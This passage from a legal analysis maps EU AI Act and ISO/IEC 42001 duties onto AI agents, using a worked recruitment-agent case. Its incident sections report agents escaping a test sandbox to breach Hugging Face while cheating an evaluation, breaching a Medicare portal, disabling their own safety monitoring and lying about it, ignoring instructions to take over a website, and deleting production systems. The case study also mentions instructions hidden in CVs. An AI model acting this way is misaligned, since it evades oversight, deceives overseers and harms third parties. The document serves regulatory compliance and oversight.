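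This reading of the requirements is persuasive for agents that keep long-term memory or continue to learn. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications, so an agent whose changes leave no trace would fail that requirement. The conclusion is weaker if a provider can detect drift but not explain it, because the provider may still be able to keep the agent within the assessed limits by stopping it whenever a measure crosses a threshold.

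Nannini and colleagues add that nobody has yet published validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. For now, a provider can reduce the problem by keeping the model and tool list fixed and starting each application with an empty memory.

### Agents marketed before the new dates

Article 111(2) spares high-risk agents that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. For an Annex III agent, with a cut-off of 2 December 2027, this works as follows:

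| Situation | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| On the market in June 2027, with only minor fixes after 2 December 2027 | No |
| On the market in June 2027, redesigned in October 2027 | No, unless another significant design change follows after the cut-off |
| On the market in June 2027, gains the power to reject applicants alone in March 2028 | Probably yes, from that change |
| First marketed in January 2028 | Yes, from the start |
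| Intended for a public authority and on the market in June 2027 | Yes, by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older agent may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of which changes the provider planned. A provider that wants to rely on Article 111 should save a complete copy of its agent just before the cut-off and document every later change.

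Drift is even harder to classify under this rule, because growing memory may change an agent's behaviour without changing its design in the ordinary sense. On a literal reading, an old loan agent could drift considerably and stay outside the high-risk rules, while a new agent that behaves the same way would have to comply. The rule also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements, though few agents are likely to go for years without a new model or major new tools.

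### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so they can check whether the system still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the provider sets out its approach in a monitoring plan.

For the loan agent, the plan should name the measures, the thresholds and the data the bank will supply. A contract needs to require the bank to supply that data. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a provider may know little about how customers use its product. If the bank connects a new database without telling the software company, the company may see fewer escalations and be unable to find out why.

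The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The July amendment replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems should not wait for the guidance, because their duties begin only three months after that date. A bank that builds its own loan agent may include the monitoring in the systems it already has under financial services law, if this achieves equivalent protection.

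### Changes and monitoring under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's "substantial modification". Clause 6.3 requires an organisation to plan changes to its management system, such as when the accounts department changes who may approve new tools. Changes to an agent, such as connecting the invoice agent to a new purchasing database, fall under clause 8's rules on operational change and repeated risk assessment.

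Clause 9.1 lets the organisation choose its measures. Control A.6.2.6 covers the operation of the AI system itself, including performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Neither requires a behavioural baseline or a drift threshold.

A software company that follows both texts can use one change procedure for all its agents. It records each change, repeats the affected tests and updates the risk assessment. For a high-risk agent, it must also decide before release whether the change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23). The accounts department can use the same records to investigate why its invoice agent has started holding back more payments, even though the Act does not require the department to monitor that agent.

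## What follows when an agent causes harm?

If a high-risk agent causes serious harm, its provider must report the incident to an authority within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases. Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Many mistakes by ordinary office agents trigger neither duty, so the companies involved often decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

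### Serious incidents with high-risk agents

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
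- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" covers agents that only make recommendations. If the loan agent marks applicants down because of their ethnic origin and a loan officer follows its recommendations, this is still a serious incident.

The European Commission's *Article 73* would require the software company that provides the loan agent to report to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred, as soon as the company establishes that the agent caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The company can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time to investigate. A bank that discovers the incident must immediately inform the software company and then the authority. If the bank cannot reach the company, it must make the report itself.

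Discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of applications. The 15-day reporting period presumably starts when the comparison reveals it, not on the day of the first unfair rejection.

The provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it may not alter the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it informs the authorities first. A provider could easily break this rule by clearing the agent's memory or rewriting its instructions, which may stop the harm but destroy the evidence. It is safer to halt the agent, save its memory, instructions, tool list and logs, and contact the authorities before repairing anything.

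The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that make a system high-risk but not Article 73 itself. The reporting duty therefore has no practical effect for Annex III agents until 2 December 2027. It also does not cover older agents that Article 111 exempts from the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still gives August 2026 as the start date, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

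### What model developers must report

Article 55 requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in the law firm act legal's commentary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

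Unlike the duty in Article 73, this one does not depend on the agent's purpose. If a general office agent built on such a model deletes a clinic's appointment records and a patient is seriously harmed as a result, the model's developer may have to report it, even though the agent is not high-risk.

Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, but the safety chapter of the GPAI Code does for developers that have signed it:

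| Type of incident | High-risk agent (Article 73) | Model (GPAI Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several Member States. If banks in many countries use the loan agent and an update makes it discriminate in all those countries, the software company may have only two days to report it.

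The Code's limit for cybersecurity breaches is particularly relevant to agents because Article 3(49) does not list such breaches as a kind of harm. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that a break-in that caused no damage was not a serious incident.

### Harms that trigger neither duty

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes two incidents that probably fall outside both reporting duties. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026, an agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

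Neither agent had an obvious high-risk purpose, so Article 73 would not apply to the same facts in the EU. The outage was serious but not irreversible, and a disruption to critical infrastructure must be both to count as a serious incident. Damage to someone's reputation does not count either, unless it also infringes an obligation that protects fundamental rights, for example under data protection law.

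If the invoice agent mistakenly sends €40,000 to a fraudster, the accounts department has no duty under the Act to tell an authority. The model's developer may never hear about the loss, and if it does, it is unlikely to treat a single payment like this as serious harm to property.

Both duties also exclude near misses, because a serious incident has to lead to harm. If a clerk stops the payment in time, neither duty requires a report, even if the same agent is about to make the same mistake at a hundred other companies.

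Other laws may still require a report. If an agent exposes personal data, the GDPR normally gives the controller 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

### Incidents under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of these smaller failures, because a nonconformity under clause 10 does not have to harm anyone. If the company's rules require approval for a new bank account and the invoice agent prepares a payment without it, the company has to deal with the failure even if the clerk stops the payment.

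Three ISO/IEC 42001 controls cover communication about problems. A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users of the AI system about incidents. A.8.3 requires a way for interested parties, such as a supplier whose payments the agent keeps withholding, to report adverse impacts. A.3.3 requires a process for raising concerns about the organisation's role in relation to an AI system, and its guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals.

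These controls set no deadline and require no report to an authority, unless the company includes its legal duties in its plan. An outside auditor may not see the record of a nonconformity until the next yearly audit. The standard can help a company learn from a near miss, but other companies that use the same agent may never hear about it.

The EU has its own channels for concerns and complaints. Article 85, reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes three tools from the AI Office: one for complaints about the systems it supervises, one for whistleblowers, and one for companies that want to report the developer of a model they build on. An employee who distrusts the company's internal process could use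 the whistleblower tool if the company provides AI systems or GPAI models.

### The Hugging Face breach

No authority has decided how the Act applies to the best-known agent incidents of 2026, so any claim about how it applies to them is an interpretation.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was part of an attempt to cheat on an evaluation.

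If the same thing happened in the EU, Article 73 would not apply, because a model under test is not a high-risk system on the market. A duty to report would more likely come from Article 55. A developer that had signed the Code, as OpenAI has, would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The developer could object that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. This objection would be weak for a model that customers in the EU already use, but stronger for an unreleased one. Under recital 115, developers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, but a recital can only help to interpret the exemption, not override it. The AI Office should soon clarify whether the exemption covers incidents involving unreleased models, because developers test their most capable agents before release.

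Hugging Face would have its own duties as the victim. If the intruder reached personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour limit would probably apply.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

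If the agent had instead breached a public health portal in Spain, Article 73 would apply only if the agent had a high-risk purpose. If the agent ran on a model with systemic risk, the developer would probably have to report under Article 55, since unauthorised access to health data may infringe data protection law. Article 3(49) sets no minimum severity for infringements of fundamental rights obligations, so the developer might still have to report even if the effects were minor.

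A signatory to the Code would have five days after becoming aware of the breach to report it if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days otherwise. If it knew in June, a report in September would be well past either deadline. Article 55 requires a report to the AI Office, but does not expressly require the developer to tell the organisation that runs the portal. That organisation would have to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR, which it cannot do until it learns of the breach. A developer that discovers such an incident should therefore also tell the victim directly.

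### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company thought the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

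Neither case would be a serious incident under Article 3(49) without resulting harm, so the same facts in the EU would not trigger a report under Article 73 or the incident duty in Article 55. The developer of a model with systemic risk would still have to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of it. A signatory to the Code must also update its risk report if new facts materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, and an agent disabling its monitoring is arguably such a fact.

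The result would be different for a high-risk agent. If the loan agent switched off the display that officers use to supervise it, the software company would have to correct the agent. If the agent then presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company would also have to investigate and inform the authority under Article 20, whether or not any applicant had been harmed.

### Who supervises which agent?

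The AI Office alone supervises GPAI models. Since 2 August 2026, under the amended Article 75, it has also had exclusive competence over AI systems built on those models if the system's provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, the AI Office would supervise an office agent that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise the loan agent if a software company built it on someone else's model.

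The European Union made four exceptions for systems from the same group as the model:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, where Article 74(6) and related rules give supervision to specialised authorities
- systems for the administration of justice

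A bank that builds a loan agent on its own GPAI model therefore stays under national supervision. Systems that EU institutions use are also outside the AI Office's competence, because the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for them.

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If a bank buys a loan agent directly from a model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the bank. If the agent harms an applicant by rejecting a loan, the two authorities may have to work out together whether the agent's design or the bank's use of it caused the harm.

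Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of responsibility and may delay intervention. The amended procedure partly supports their concern. A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider that the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to announce whether it will.

Incident reports could also fail to reach the authority that needs them. Providers under the AI Office's supervision send their Article 73 reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the Member State where the provider or its representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the harm occurred in Portugal, this rule does not ensure that the Portuguese authority receives the information.

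### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office's enforcement powers over model developers also began on 2 August 2026. For the AI systems it supervises, the Office can inspect business premises, order companies to preserve data and make a company's promises legally binding.

In September, the Commission looked into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) calls this an investigation, but the spokesperson it quotes said only that OpenAI had submitted an incident report and that the Commission was in close contact with the company and monitoring the situation.

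The AI Office then took the more formal step of sending information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events.

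On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. There had been no fine or final decision over an agent by then.

The timing of the German and Hugging Face incidents could limit any fines. The model duties already applied when both incidents happened, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaching them until 2 August 2026. The Commission may find it easier to fine a company for a failure that continued after that date, or for a misleading reply, than for the original incident.

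### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for operators of AI systems, and Article 101 sets those for GPAI model providers. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. The table combines artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* with the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
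| Breach of the listed duties of providers and deployers, or of Article 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Intentional or negligent breach by a GPAI model provider | €15 million or 3% |

Papers that give €30 million or 6% as the highest fine are using figures from the Commission's 2021 proposal.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99 caps fines at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The July 2026 amendment extended this to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore pay at most €3 million for breaching its provider duties, but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice. Article 101 does not lower the cap for smaller model developers.

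Member States set their own penalties for failing to report a serious incident, since Article 99(4) does not list that breach, so the fine may depend on the country. The AI Office can fine the providers it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover for breaching any applicable provision. To enforce an order, it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

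### Compensation for the people harmed

Fines do not compensate the people harmed, but the revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data caused by a defective agent. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan, and companies cannot claim under it. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the accounts department therefore has to rely on its contract and national law.

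### Are the authorities too small?

Stan reports that the AI Office unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the new powers began. Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that supervising agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. OpenAI's 19 published cases alone could occupy much of a unit that size, which also has to evaluate new models from other developers.

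The Commission responds that enforcement has begun. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, pointed to the information requests and said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The amended Act also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and allows the Office to appoint outside experts and borrow staff from national authorities.

This answers only part of the objection. The requirement for adequate resources does not change the budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular sum. The AI Office can recover its costs only from companies that have broken the rules, and the fines go to the general EU budget. Outside experts can help test an agent, but officials still have to decide what to investigate and defend that decision in court.

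The first requests became public about ten weeks after the powers began, which suggests that a small unit can act against two prominent companies but is little evidence of whether the AI Office could handle dozens of cases at once. National authorities face a larger task from December 2027, when they become responsible for most high-risk agents that companies build on other developers' models. The EU said it postponed the high-risk rules partly because these authorities were set up late, and EUbusiness notes that effective enforcement still depends on Member States designating them properly and giving them enough resources.

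## How do the duties apply to one recruitment agent?

In this invented case, a software firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's language model and first sells it in January 2028, when the high-risk duties for Annex III systems already apply. A private furniture manufacturer buys the agent and receives 400 applications for one post as a maintenance engineer. The agent reads the CVs, searches the web, ranks the candidates, books interviews with twelve of them and sends rejections to the other 388.

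### Classification and roles

The agent is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III because it filters applications and evaluates candidates. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, it remains high-risk even if recruiters can override its ranking. That makes sense, since few recruiters would read 400 CVs with equal care after seeing a ranked list.

The firm cannot claim an exemption because the agent uses personal data to judge people's skills and likely performance, which is profiling. Some of its functions could be exempt if the firm sold them separately. The Commission's examples include a tool that sends personalised acknowledgements and one that organises CVs in a searchable database. In this product, these functions support a ranking, so the firm has to treat the whole agent as high-risk.

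The model developer is the provider of the GPAI model, the software firm is the provider of the agent, and the manufacturer (from here on, the employer) is the deployer. The employer remains only a deployer unless it rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes the agent.

### Tools and permissions

Nannini and colleagues list an applicant tracking system, a calendar, email and an internal HR database as typical connections for a recruitment agent. The firm leaves out the HR database because the agent does not need data on current staff to assess applicants. It gives the agent five tools:

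| Tool | Data | People affected | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant files | CVs and letters, sometimes with health or family details | Applicants, referees | Read files for this vacancy only |
| Web search | Licence numbers, names of past employers | Applicants, people the search confuses with them | Search approved registers and company websites only |
| Ranking | Scores and reasons for each criterion | Applicants | Add scores, but never hide or delete an application |
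| Calendar | Free times, accessibility requests | Invited candidates, interviewers | See free times and create interviews |
| Email | Addresses, status of each application | Applicants, anyone who shares their mailbox | Send fixed texts to addresses on file |

The web search needs the tightest limits. Searching for an applicant by name could reveal the applicant's religion or an illness, or find a different person with the same name. So the agent searches by licence number or company name, and software outside the model blocks social media.

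Candidates can use the calendar to ask for a sign language interpreter or a longer interview. Such a request may reveal a disability, so the firm keeps it from the ranking tool. The firm also separates the component that reads CVs from the email and calendar tools, in case an applicant hides an instruction in a CV.

### Actions that need approval

The agent can read CVs, check registers and produce a provisional ranking on its own, because these steps do not affect applicants until someone acts on the result. A recruiter then approves the twelve candidates for interview. The agent books the interviews without further approval, because the employer can easily reschedule them.

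A recruiter decides every rejection individually, and the email software blocks any rejection that lacks that decision. The employer cannot recall a rejection, and the applicant may stop waiting and accept another job. A genuine human decision also reduces the risk of breaching Article 22 of the GDPR.

At three minutes each, the 388 decisions take 19 hours and 24 minutes. Reading all 400 applications for five minutes each would take more than 33 hours, so the agent still saves time. If the employer gives the recruiter one afternoon for the whole list, it has not arranged effective oversight.

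### Tests, logs and notices

Before release, the firm sets its thresholds and tests the agent on complete applications, from CV to email. The tests include CVs with hidden instructions, foreign diplomas or names that several people share. The firm also tries to send rejections without approval, and every attempt must fail.

The firm can learn little about bias from one vacancy. Suppose 160 of the 400 applicants are women, but only three of the twelve invited candidates are. Random selection would produce three or fewer women about 22% of the time. The firm can learn more by giving the agent pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a woman's first name and the other a man's. Suppose the agent invites only one of the pair in 40 cases, and in 30 of them it chooses the CV with the man's name. If the names made no difference, a result at least this bad for women would occur about once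 in 900 tests.

The log contains an entry for each tool call, the version of the ranking criteria, the scores of all 400 applicants and the recruiter's decisions. ISACA suggests keeping logs for 180 to 365 days, depending on risk. The lower figure is slightly short of the AI Act's six-month minimum, which is at least 181 days. The employer should also consider how long applicants have to bring a discrimination claim under national law.

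The log also shows how quickly each recruiter works. Using the agent to rate recruiters from this data would be a separate high-risk use under point 4(b).

The employer tells applicants on the application page that it uses a high-risk AI system to help select candidates. If current employees can apply, the employer also informs them and their representatives before it starts using the agent. The firm builds an AI notice into the agent's emails and marks any text the agent generates. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the employer bases it on the log and the recruiter's reasons.

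### Conformity route and triggers for reassessment

The firm uses internal control, so it needs no notified body. The Commission may later require outside assessment for recruitment systems, under Article 43(6) of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke. If the firm is small, it may provide its technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission has to create.

ISACA recommends a conformity file that links each requirement to a test and its evidence. The firm could link Article 14's oversight requirement to the attempted rejections and the log entries showing that the email software blocked them. The firm then signs the EU declaration of conformity, registers the agent and adds a digital CE marking that users can easily reach through the interface. It keeps the declaration and technical documentation for ten years.

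The two companies also agree on events that require a fresh look at the agent:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| The firm plans a new tool or wider permissions | It decides before release whether this is a substantial modification |
| The developer releases a new model version | The firm repeats all tests before switching |
| The employer wants to use the agent for promotions | It waits, because this changes the intended purpose |
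| Recruiters reverse 2% of proposed rejections instead of the usual 10% | The employer plants errors to check whether recruiters still read the files |
| Results for one group leave the agreed range across several vacancies | The firm investigates and suspends the ranking if necessary |
| The agent sends a rejection without a recruiter's decision | The employer stops the agent, saves the log and informs the firm |

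A trigger starts an investigation, which may lead to a new conformity assessment. The agent begins each vacancy with an empty memory to limit drift.

### Why the employer owes no Article 27 assessment

The employer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It is a private manufacturer that provides no public services, and recruitment is not one of the credit and insurance uses that the article also covers. A private hospital or school that used the same agent might have to carry one out.

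The employer probably needs a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. The article requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, such as when an organisation bases decisions that significantly affect them on systematic and extensive automated evaluation. The decision need not be fully automated, so the duty applies even though a recruiter is involved. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the employer to use the firm's instructions when carrying out the assessment.

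This second assessment fills much of the gap, because it requires the employer to consider how its own recruitment could harm applicants. But the employer does not normally have to send the result to an authority, whereas Article 27 would require it to. National law may add duties, since Article 2(11) allows Member States to give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

### The duties and their nearest match in ISO/IEC 42001

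ISACA also suggests a one-page register of obligations for each high-risk system. The table below could be a starting point for one. A bold "None" marks a duty, or part of one, that has no equivalent in the standard.

| Duty and AI Act article | Responsible | Nearest clause or control | Evidence | What autonomy adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices (5) | Firm, employer | **None** | Check of each tool and use | The agent may find a banned tactic nobody designed |
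| Support AI literacy (4) | Firm, employer | 7.2 | Training records | Recruiters must understand steps they do not see |
| Disclose the AI and mark its output (50(1), (2)) | Firm | A.8.2 for information; **none** for marking | Notices, marked sample emails | The agent writes to people who never chose to use it |
| Document the model (53) | Model developer | A.10.3, for the firm as customer | Model documentation | The firm needs to know about weaknesses in tool use |
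| Manage risks (9) | Firm | 6.1.2 to 6.1.4, A.5 | Inventory of actions, risk file | Harmless tools can cause harm in combination |
| Manage data (10) | Firm | A.7 | Data records, bias tests | The agent collects new data after testing |
| Keep technical documentation (11, 18) | Firm | 7.5, A.6.2.7 | Annex IV file | Tools and permissions are part of the design |
| Keep logs (12, 19, 26(6)) | Firm, employer | A.6.2.8 | One entry per tool call | The final ranking does not show how the agent reached it |
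| Provide instructions (13) | Firm | A.8.2 | Instructions, results for each group | The employer needs a list of tools and safe stopping points |
| Enable and staff human oversight (14, 26(2)) | Firm, employer | 7.2, A.9.2 | Approval records, planted errors | The agent may act before anyone looks |
| Ensure accuracy and robustness (15(1) to (4)) | Firm | A.6.2.4 | Test report | Small errors add up over many steps |
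| Ensure cybersecurity (15(5)) | Firm | **None** for access rights; use ISO/IEC 27001 | Attack and permission tests | A CV can contain instructions |
| Run a quality management system (17) | Firm | 4 to 10, in part | Procedures checked against EN 18286 | Changes to prompts and tools need control |
| Agree terms with suppliers (25(4)) | Firm, suppliers | A.10.2, A.10.3 | Signed agreements | The agent may call new services while running |
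| Assess conformity, declare, mark, register (43, 47 to 49) | Firm | **None** | Declaration, CE marking, database entry | The assessment must cover every permitted action |
| Use the agent properly and monitor it (26(1), (4), (5)) | Employer | 9.1, A.7.4, A.9.4 | Monitoring reports | Correct results can hide improper steps |
| Inform workers and applicants (26(7), (11)) | Employer | A.8.5, in part | Dated notices | Applicants cannot see the agent's web checks |
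| Explain decisions (86) | Employer | **None** | Log, recruiter's reasons | The agent's own explanation may be wrong |
| Reassess after a substantial modification (43(4)) | Firm | 8.1 for changes; **none** for the legal test | Reasoned decision on each change | Behaviour can drift without a release |
| Monitor after release (72) | Firm | 9.1, A.6.2.6 | Monitoring plan, comparison with baseline | The firm must track actions as well as accuracy |
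| Correct faults and report serious incidents (20, 73) | Firm; employer informs it | 10.2, A.8.4; **none** for reports to authorities | Incident file, reports | One fault can affect hundreds of people quickly |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (27) | Nobody in this case | 6.1.4, A.5 | Not required | Not applicable |

The last column shows where evidence that would be enough for a simple scoring program may not be enough for an agent. It does not add legal duties.

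A control that matches a legal duty can also be too weak to satisfy it. ISACA recommends drafting serious incident reports within 72 hours of detection. That is fast enough for most incidents, but too slow for a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days.

### Three changes to the case

**The agent only schedules interviews.** A recruiter chooses the twelve candidates without the agent, which then finds times and sends reminders. Interview scheduling is exempt, so most of the duties in the table no longer apply, but the firm must still document the exemption and register the agent. The agent would lose the exemption if it started offering the best times to the candidates it considered strongest, because it would then be evaluating them.

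**The employer adds a tool that scores social media.** The agent was already high-risk and remains so. The Commission gives a similar example, a background check that combines official records with social network history and other online information. The firm had blocked social media in its assessment, and the new tool affects data quality, accuracy and bias. The employer has therefore probably made a substantial modification and become the provider responsible for the agent.

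The employer would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a new conformity assessment. The firm would have to help. Providers that ruled out high-risk use are exempt from this duty, but the firm could hardly rely on that exception because it sold the agent for recruitment, a high-risk use.

The employer must also consider the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c), which covers scores that are based on people's social behaviour over time and lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. A score that lowers an engineer's chances because of years of private holiday posts comes close to that description. The Commission's example implies that not every check of such posts is banned, but the employer would need a convincing link between the posts and the job, and would do better to leave the tool out.

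**If the employer sells the agent to other manufacturers under its own brand**, it becomes the provider of that product, unless its contract with the firm allocates the obligations differently. This applies even though the employer has not changed the software. The employer can reuse the firm's tests, but it has to take responsibility for the declaration of conformity. The firm remains the provider of the copies it sells under its own brand.

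| Duty | Only schedules | Social media scores | Employer's brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk provider duties | Only documentation of the exemption and registration remain | Probably move to the employer, with a new conformity assessment | Move to the employer, unless the contract differs |
| High-risk deployer duties | No longer apply | Stay with the employer | Each customer has them for its own recruitment |
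| Prohibited practices | No change | New check for social scoring | No change |
| AI notices and marking | Stay with the firm | Probably move to the employer | Probably move to the employer |
| Article 27 assessment | Not required | Still not required | Required if a customer is, for example, a public hospital |
| Data protection assessment | May be unnecessary | Employer must revise it | Each customer must consider its own |
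| ISO/IEC 42001, if the employer uses it | Lighter risk treatment may be enough | Development controls in A.6 and A.7 become relevant | The employer's role and possibly its certificate's scope change |

### What binds the companies in December 2026?

If the employer ran the same recruitment in December 2026, only the first four rows of the mapping table would apply: prohibited practices, AI literacy, disclosure and marking, and the model developer's duties. The GDPR would also apply, including its rules on impact assessments and automated decisions. The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, so the employer could not justify the social media tool by pointing to the later start date for the high-risk duties.

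The remaining duties take practical effect on 2 December 2027. The articles on conformity assessment, registration, monitoring and explanations, like the one on incident reporting, formally apply from August 2026, but they depend on the postponed high-risk classification.

Until 2 December 2027, the firm could sell the ranking agent without a conformity assessment, and the AI Act would not require the employer to assign a trained recruiter to oversee it. If the firm put the agent on the market before that date, the high-risk duties would begin only once it significantly changed the design. An employer that buys such an agent can still ask for the bias tests, logs and approval steps in its contract.
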